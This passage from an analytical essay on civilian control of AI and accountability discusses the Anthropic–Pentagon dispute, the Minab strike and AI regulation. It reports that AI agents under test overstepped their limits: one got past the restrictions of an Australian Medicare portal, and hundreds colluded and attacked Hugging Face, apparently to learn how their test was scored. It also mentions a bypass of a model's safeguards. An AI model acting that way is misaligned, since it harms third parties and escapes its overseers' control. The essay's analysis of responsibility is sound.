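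Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with it.

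The formal designations came on March 3. Harris and Cho explain in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Hegseth used two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers Pentagon purchases for national security systems, and section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The main justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he complained about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing the memorandum, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

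Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's relations with the government worsened further in June, when the Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign access to two new Anthropic models.

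### Two laws and two opposite rulings

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing the company for criticizing it, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by acting without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The law also did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated business.

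Lin also examined the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude. The government had conceded by then that the company has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down, and its restrictions exist only in the contract.

On September 25 a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation 2–1, in a decision written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude once refused researchers' questions at another agency, and that Anthropic had objected under its terms to a possible military operation; a refusal during a real operation could lead to deaths.

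| | Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Does a supply chain risk require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get due process? | No, because the penalty came first | Yes, because it got prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
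| Result | The designation and the wider ban on contractors are void | The Pentagon may keep Anthropic's products out of its systems |

The courts differ over intent partly because of the wording. Section 4713 refers to a risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority read as including manipulation without malice. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this law also required malicious intent. Wording is a weaker explanation for their difference over motive, since both courts were judging the same events. Lin's account seems more convincing on the public announcements, which attacked the company's ideology and came before the formal findings. The appeals court is more convincing on a narrow exclusion, because a department can reasonably refuse a supplier whose terms it can't accept.

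The evidence of refusals is weaker than it sounds. According to Lin's order, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. At the May hearing, the judges in the majority also worried about unpredictability. Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

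On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Rehearings are rare, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling make one more likely here.

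### May a supplier limit what a government does?

The government argues that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If every supplier attached its own moral limits, the powers of the armed forces would depend on which companies sold to them. The government also argues that soldiers need to know a tool will work in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026) makes the government's case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

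The Pentagon's best evidence is Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025. He says Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. If this is accurate, a company employee could have decided whether a military operation went ahead as planned. That kind of authority goes beyond setting the conditions of a sale and is close to having a place in the chain of command.

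Anthropic's case is that sellers routinely decide what to sell and for what purpose, and that it knew its own product. A firm that believes its model will misidentify targets has good reason not to sell it for autonomous attacks. The Pentagon had accepted the two prohibitions for about two years, and had praised Claude in that time. Anthropic couldn't see a breach and had no technical means to prevent one, so "veto power" is a strange description of the contract term. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

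By May 1, according to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had agreements with eight technology companies, including Google and xAI, to use their AI in classified systems. The government could have ended its contract and bought from one of them, as Lin agreed it was free to do. A supplier's refusal would matter much more if no one else could provide a capability the country urgently needed. Invoking the Defense Production Act might then be more honest than calling the supplier a security risk, because the government would have to argue openly that it needed the product.

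Anthropic's position is therefore stronger on limits it announces before a sale, and the Pentagon's is stronger on exceptions during operations. Neither point justifies penalties that reach beyond the Pentagon's own purchases. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, another law firm, asks in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) whether a logistics contractor that refuses to send employees into a war zone without protection would now be a supply chain risk too. A court could probably treat that case differently, but the example shows why contractors with no stake in AI are worried.

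The two sides no longer describe the dispute in the same way. Freedom Bunker reports that on November 20 Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two prohibitions in the court record. He may have been describing the commercial terms or the practical effect of the prohibitions, but Anthropic's position would be harder to defend if the company had ruled out that much military work.

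### Law, the executive and the firm

Three kinds of authority could have kept Claude out of autonomous weapons. Congress could have passed a law that would bind the president and that courts could enforce. The president or the secretary of defense could have issued an order, as the Defense Department did with Directive 3000.09, and could later withdraw it. Anthropic could set terms of sale, and it did. The first two are forms of civilian control, but the company's terms are a private restraint that new management or a need for revenue could end without any vote.

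Trump and Hegseth objected on a sound principle to a company deciding how the military fights, but removing the company's limits doesn't mean a civilian official will decide instead. Under a contract that allows "all lawful uses", Congress decides where it has legislated, and the executive branch decides everywhere else. If the secretary adds no further rules, those remaining decisions fall to anyone with a login. A president who wants to decide personally how the military uses AI needs narrower orders to his own department as well as broader contracts with suppliers.

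Amodei identifies a gap of this kind in his argument about surveillance. If AI makes it easy to combine scattered records about millions of people, the practice may be legal mainly because legislators never imagined it. Congress is the right body to close the gap, and its slowness does not justify leaving the job to a company permanently. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be the only limit from outside the executive branch. That limit is useful to anyone who distrusts the current administration, but the freedom to refuse would also let a supplier obstruct a policy that most voters want.

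### Would military AI meet the conditions for delegation?

The Pentagon's general use of AI meets few of the conditions for delegation that the nuclear and cyber cases suggested. "Any lawful use" is easy to state, but it permits more with each more capable model. A clerk can more easily check whether a document is classified than whether a model's advice is correct or an unusual use is lawful. Authority should be delegated to few people, but more than a million have received it.

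Putting a time limit on the permission would be easier. According to Lin's order, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace an old one on military systems, and the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before operational use. Civilian officials could review what staff may do with the model whenever a new one is tested. The order describes tests of how the model behaves, which don't settle what the department should permit.

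Autonomous weapons come closer to meeting the conditions. Named officials approve each type, and the directive calls for limits on where and how long a weapon can operate. The fiscal year 2025 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to report to Congress annually through 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A program that recommends targets but leaves the choice to a person could be exempt from both the senior review and the report.

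Failing the conditions matters little for travel forms, where a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it, but it does matter for tools that help choose targets or prepare options for the president. The Pentagon could extend the senior review in Directive 3000.09 to those tools themselves, with civilian officials deciding which units may use each one, for what kinds of target, and when the permission expires. This would slow the adoption of some useful tools. The president would not have to approve each use, just as he does not approve each artillery round.

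### Why the theory stops at the barracks gate

Civil-military theory addresses the risk that the people a society arms for its protection will abuse their power. CSIS notes that a larger and more capable force defends society better but also poses a greater risk of abuse. In Feaver's theory, the civilian principal can demand obedience from the military agent because the agent holds force that belongs to the public.

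A person who uses a chatbot to write a novel or plan a business has no such duty. The government didn't hire her or lend her its power, so she isn't shirking if she does something officials would rather she didn't. Civilians in a free society may generally do what the law doesn't forbid, and holding them to the military standard would make them the government's subordinates.

Private AI use can still do serious harm, including to people who never agreed to it. Criminal law, liability and regulation deal with such harm, but a private company that gained enough power through AI to coerce others might need stronger limits. Contractors are a harder case because an engineer who runs a targeting tool for the Pentagon works for a private firm but takes part in the public use of force. Civilian control should cover that work, but not her use of the same model to write a novel at home.

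## Who answers when many people authorized the use

Civilian control determines who may order the use of force, but not who must answer for an accident in which everyone followed the rules. After a US nuclear strike, an investigator would at least know who ordered it. But an AI agent may do harm after a developer, a cloud provider, an employer and a user have each permitted something slightly different, and each can plausibly blame the others.

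### Scattered, missing and misplaced blame

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each official individually, asking whether that person's act or failure to act helped cause the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known nothing, and blaming the whole organization, because that lets each member escape blame.

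The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different difficulty in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally answer for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning, it may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them for that behavior. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and found that none of them could fairly be blamed. Since he believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for its deaths, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

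In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

The insurance broker's AI agent that merged a father's and a son's records can illustrate all of these. Suppose the son, who no longer gets renewal notices, lets his policy lapse, and his house then burns down.

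If the administrator gave the agent too much access, management skipped the trial run and the sales manager described the task carelessly, this is a case of many hands, in which there is plenty of fault but each person has a small share. If everyone took reasonable care and the agent merged the records because of a quirk that no sensible test would have revealed, nobody seems to be at fault, and there is a responsibility gap. If the agent asked the sales manager to approve the merge but showed him only one name and one address, and the broker fired him for saying yes, he is the moral crumple zone.

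### Assigning duties in advance

Some philosophers reply that there is no real gap, because a society can decide beforehand who must answer for a machine. Employers already pay for harm their employees do at work, even when the employer could not have foreseen it. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), a response to Sparrow, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that the important question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that the public has a responsibility to regulate its design and manufacture. If a regulator sets a reliability standard, someone can answer for failing to meet it even if no one could have predicted the particular death.

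Unpredictability also excuses people less than Matthias supposed. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that testers can measure how often an AI system errs but can't easily predict its behavior in a single case. An army that knows its tool is wrong a tenth of the time can foresee that it will hit some family by mistake, even if it can't foresee which one.

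Amoroso and colleagues apply this reasoning to Israel's reported use of AI to list bombing targets in Gaza. Anonymous sources told the magazines +972 and Local Call that one system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that a military accepting such an error rate accepts unlawful attacks as a virtual certainty, which can make the state responsible, and individuals too if the conduct amounts to a war crime. The figures are hard to verify, but the argument would apply to any known error rate too high for the purpose.

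The reply works better for liability than for blame, because a company can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. Matthias and Sparrow were mainly asking who deserves blame, so someone who thinks every wrongful death must be somebody's fault will still see a gap. Most victims would probably gain more from a party that has to explain, pay and change its practice than from finding someone to blame.

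Assigning a duty can also create a crumple zone. The broker could name the sales manager as the person responsible for every merger, but that would be unfair unless he could see the relevant facts, had time to check them, and could refuse safely. Amoroso and colleagues describe a bad incentive: an operator who overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong will take the blame personally, while one who accepts a harmful recommendation can blame the AI, so a cautious employee will tend to agree with it.

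### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public products, and had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent got past the Medicare website's restrictions and opened public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

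The main dates are these:

- June 18, or the early morning of June 19 in Australia: the agent enters the portal.
- August 12: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion.
- September 10: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.
- September 11: agency staff see the email, which had gone to an inbox for security tips from the public.
- September 15: the agency confirms the weakness.
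- September 24: Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement becomes public in Australia.
- October 6: OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to report it. The prime minister's office had to wait nine more days after the email.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Marles also said that contacts with three other Australian websites seemed entirely normal, but Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI has since confirmed its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal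 and state government websites.

| | Part in causing it | Could they have prevented it? | When they knew | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Carried out the intrusion | It has no duty that anyone could enforce | Does not apply | None; OpenAI can retrain or retire the model |
| OpenAI staff who ran the evaluation | Let a model with fewer safeguards use the internet | Yes, with tighter limits or live monitoring | Not publicly established | Discipline by their employer |
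| OpenAI as a company | Developed the model and ran the test | Yes | By August 12 | Legal action, if it broke Australian law; new regulation |
| Services Australia | Ran an old portal with a weakness | Probably, by replacing or repairing it | September 11, when staff saw the email | Action by ministers; questions in parliament |
| Australian ministers | Oversaw the agency | Only indirectly | Prime minister's office: nine days after the email | Parliament and voters |

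The many-hands problem is mild among the organizations. OpenAI ran the test, had the best chance to prevent the intrusion and knew about it first. Services Australia's weakness made the intrusion possible, but that doesn't excuse OpenAI. The problem is harder inside OpenAI, since it is unclear from public accounts who approved internet access for a model with fewer safeguards, or who decided to wait before telling Australia.

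Kwon gave two reasons for the delay. OpenAI wanted to understand more first, and its staff saw the matter as technical and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The second reason comes from KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Neither reason involves a responsibility gap. By August, people at OpenAI knew what the agent had done in June, and what happened next was an ordinary human decision, even if nobody could have predicted the agent's actions.

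Mark Bovens's definition of accountability requires questioning, judgment and possible consequences. Members of the Australian committee questioned Kwon, and its chair, Jo Briskey, passed judgment by calling the incident "utterly unacceptable". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). At the time of the hearing, OpenAI had explained and apologized, but nobody had imposed a penalty, and the government was still considering whether the intrusion had broken the law.

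Australia's government also has to answer for failing to detect the intrusion. Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed it.

### An attack that no person ordered

OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion because of a more serious one. From July 11 to 13, 2026, a large group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test of their cyber skills that was not supposed to involve attacking a real company. On July 20 OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

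METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on August 26. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

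It is misleading to treat seven hundred agents as an extreme case of many hands. Thompson's method works because each official can give reasons, accept blame and behave differently out of fear of punishment. To repair the system, engineers may need to know which agent did what, but they won't find anyone who can answer for the work, however finely they divide it among the agents.

The people who could answer for the attack had earlier chosen the task, the number of agents, the barriers around the test and how closely to watch it. None of them ordered the attack, and perhaps none expected it. In many countries, the law has long held the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for harm it does after escaping, without proof that the keeper intended the harm. A similar rule would make OpenAI liable for the damage to Hugging Face even if OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions. Whether any employee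 deserves blame depends on what that person knew about the risk.

That knowledge changes with each incident. The agent entered the Medicare portal about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed in June, it would have had a warning that its agents could leave the bounds of a test. In early July, OpenAI could still use Matthias's excuse to some degree, but a developer whose agents escape in the same way today can hardly call the escape unforeseeable.

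### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

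The Pentagon has openly described using AI to plan attacks in Iran. Its staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports senior officials' statements that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee in May that the department had four times as many users and needed less time to synchronize targeting. None of this establishes what the software did with the school.

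Early accounts of the school strike in Iran blamed people. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign to explain why. The site was probably on a list of fixed targets that US Central Command had compiled over decades, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the target records did not reflect the change.

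Bloomberg's October account of the Pentagon's own investigation gives AI a larger part. Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding its flaws, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. An analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026).

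CNN's sources say that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that people ignored them to save time, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. In Bloomberg's account, by contrast, some staff were waiting for the software to catch a problem. Both accounts could be true of different systems or different people, but the difference matters for blame, since ignoring a warning is worse than failing to receive one.

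| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The United States hit the school | US investigators, as reported by several outlets; images and video | Strong |
| Staff used Maven to help choose targets in Iran | Public statements by senior officials | Strong |
| The targeting database wrongly listed the site as military | Officials familiar with the investigation | Fairly strong |
| Staff relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence | Officials who spoke to Bloomberg | Plausible, but the report is unpublished |
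| Staff ignored warnings to recheck | Three sources who spoke to CNN | Alleged |
| AI chose to attack the school on its own | No evidence in the published accounts | Unsupported |

The most likely explanation is that an old human error went uncaught because too few people rechecked it during a fast, AI-assisted process. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the Pentagon had cut staff who work on protecting civilians. Lawfare published an argument that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment. That argument fits the evidence better than blaming the software or one careless analyst.

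Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. If so, formal responsibility for the strike lies with the commander who approved it and the superiors who set the terms, up to the secretary of defense and the president, and not with Palantir. But an approval can be formally valid even if the officer had no time to question the record behind it. Critics warned at a hearing in Washington on September 16 that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

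Some proposed remedies would not have caught the error at Minab. In July three House members introduced a bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), but the mistaken database entry might have counted as one. An amendment that Representative Ansari (2026) proposed in June would require a report on whether any AI tool selected or engaged targets without a person's direct involvement. Probably none did at Minab, although staff may still have relied on the software too much. A more useful check would compare each target with recent evidence that didn't come from the same database.

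### What the law requires of whom

The European Union's AI Act tries to assign duties in advance, dividing them between the developer, which it calls the "provider", and the deployer. The most extensive duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit.

| | Developer of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it | Assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority |
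| During use | Track how the system performs and correct faults | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if it may be dangerous |
| Records | Build in automatic logs and keep those it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| After a serious incident | Report to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of it | Tell the developer at once, then the authorities |

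Requiring overseers to have authority and training guards against crumple zones, because a company can't comply by naming a clerk who lacks the power to stop the system. The Act also covers changes of use, so an office that starts using a general chatbot to rank job applicants can itself take on the provider's duties.

These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Separate duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

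The Act would probably not have governed any of the three incidents, even if they had happened in Europe. It exempts military uses, and it largely exempts research and testing before a product's release, which is when both OpenAI intrusions took place. Its definition of a serious incident centers on harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights, so opening aggregate statistics might not qualify. A 15-day limit would still have shortened Australia's wait after August 12 by two weeks. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a rule.

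In military law, responsibility starts with the person in command. Those who plan an attack or decide to carry it out must take precautions against harming civilians. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. Broadly, this requires that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

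Command responsibility, the doctrine that can make commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes, fits AI mistakes poorly. An AI system can't commit a crime as a subordinate, and an officer who mistakes a school for a barracks usually lacks the intent that a war crime requires. If no subordinate committed a crime, the doctrine doesn't apply. The commander may still be at fault for his own conduct, such as approving a review process too hurried to work. US military law punishes neglect of duty without requiring intent to harm.

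In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges because, it said, they had not known they were hitting a hospital.

A UN fact-finding mission took a harsher view of Minab, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal trial requires, and the report isn't binding. A state can be responsible for what its forces did even if no court convicts an individual, which helps when dozens of people's contributions are hard to separate.

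### What logs and incident reports can prove

A good log can show which account started a task, what an agent did and when, and whether somebody clicked "approve". The log could clear the broker's sales manager by showing that the request contained only one name and one address. Such records matter most when many people gave permission, because they show what each person permitted.

A log can't show whether the person who clicked had read or understood the request. It may include a model's written reasoning, but that text isn't a reliable account of what caused the model's behavior. A record also doesn't prove that the right person knew what was in it. The analyst's note about Minab was on file for years, in a system that the people choosing targets apparently didn't consult.

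Keeping records also achieves little unless someone examines them. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data with help from its own models, and it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide. At that scale, reviewers depend on AI to decide what a human should see, so a flaw in the reviewing model could cause an incident that was missed when it happened to be missed again in the review.

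An incident report adds an explanation, usually from the party with the most to lose. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, but that does not prove that no access took place. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable Australian case, which is reassuring only if its search would have recognized one. Services Australia could independently test part of OpenAI's account, and its staff confirmed that the weakness existed.

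The opinion article *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026) proposes that the military document every operational use of AI so that others can audit it. This is sensible, but the records would also need to preserve what the officer saw on the screen and how long he or she had to decide. Someone outside the chain of command must also be able to read them. Three senior senators have asked for the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to have unrestricted access to records about Minab and another reported AI failure, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

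### Finding an author and holding one to account

Officials designed the procedure for ordering a nuclear strike to make clear who gave the order, but many other people may contribute to it. If a warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles and the president retaliated, the president would have given the order, but the people who built, tested and trusted that system would share responsibility for the mistake. Amoroso and colleagues note that lawyers have paid little attention to whether a state can excuse such an attack by saying it honestly believed it was defending itself. Nobody has to approve the president's decision beforehand, and afterwards there may be no working Congress or court to judge it.

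Minab shows that a government can identify who carried out an attack without holding anyone to account. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By mid-October, more than seven months later, the Pentagon had not released its investigation, and officials intended to wait at least until after the November elections. As late as November 2, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask the department about AI targeting.

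Those elections gave Democrats control of both houses, and with it the power to investigate. Some members have said they will pursue Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and one Republican plans to seek his impeachment, according to The Times of Israel's *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*. Impeachment would hold a senior official responsible, but the charges might concern the war as a whole and leave the failures at Minab unexplained.

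In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, no person had ordered the attack, but OpenAI had to explain it and changed its practice afterwards. Kwon said that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and sounds an alarm if they misuse the internet. When agents hacked another Australian system around the end of September, OpenAI warned the New South Wales government within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for the Medicare notice.

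That is one example, reported by the company itself, but it shows the advantage of a technology whose failures are often small enough to learn from. The advantage depends on noticing the small failures, which OpenAI didn't do in June, and not every use of the technology has it. After Minab, Palantir built new tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets, but they came too late for the people in the school. According to Albergotti, the military already has people review its targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which would be a good time to require a recent image of each one.

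## Whether AI use could be centrally controlled, and whether it should be

Incident reports and legal duties leave decisions about using AI with the many people who make them now. A government could instead try to take over those decisions, as the United States did with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. The United States came closest to doing this with AI in June 2026, when one letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from every customer for nearly three weeks.

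### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and anyone could use it, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. A week earlier, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 had called for a framework in which the government and developers would evaluate advanced models together. Harris and Cho note that participation was to be voluntary.

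At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

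CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) makes clear that the directive did not order a shutdown for the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company still suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, because the directive took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

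Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Companies therefore had to look for software that called the models automatically. An agent shared by an office could be a problem if one person there was a foreign national, even if that person had never opened Claude.

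The grounds for the order are still in dispute. The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), researchers at Amazon had reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and other companies had raised similar concerns. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that officials feared users would soon gain access to capabilities that Anthropic had called dangerous.

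Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. In its own tests, several less capable models, including some from other companies, produced the same results as Fable 5. CyberScoop also found it odd that the order rested on capabilities that were not cutting-edge. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Officials may also have reasoned that a small flaw in the safeguards suggested larger ones. That worry is fair, but it applies to any model, since Anthropic thinks no developer can make one completely resistant to such methods. It therefore doesn't explain why the government restricted only Anthropic's model.

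On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new automated filter, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

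In a letter quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". He said publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He used the word "approve" even though the process was supposed to be voluntary four weeks earlier.

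The case shows that a government can stop a model within hours if it is hosted, meaning it runs on computers that the developer or its partners control. Officials needed only a company that was subject to US law and willing to obey, so they didn't have to find users or seize machines.

The order also shows how coarse this power is. It sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to who intends harm. Under its terms, an American criminal could have kept access that a French nurse would have lost. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so everyone lost access to Fable 5, including people using it for harmless tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

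Haste explains part of this. With a month's notice, Anthropic could have asked customers for identity documents, as banks do, although some lawful users would have refused or had none. But the documents wouldn't have shown what customers planned to do with a model. And if Anthropic is right that other models on the market had the capability that worried officials, it remained available after the two products were suspended.

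Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, called the episode an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". A manager at the software security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security leaders are now wary of relying on hosted models that can suddenly become unavailable. Anthropic said the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a process set by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

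### Permissive action links for AI

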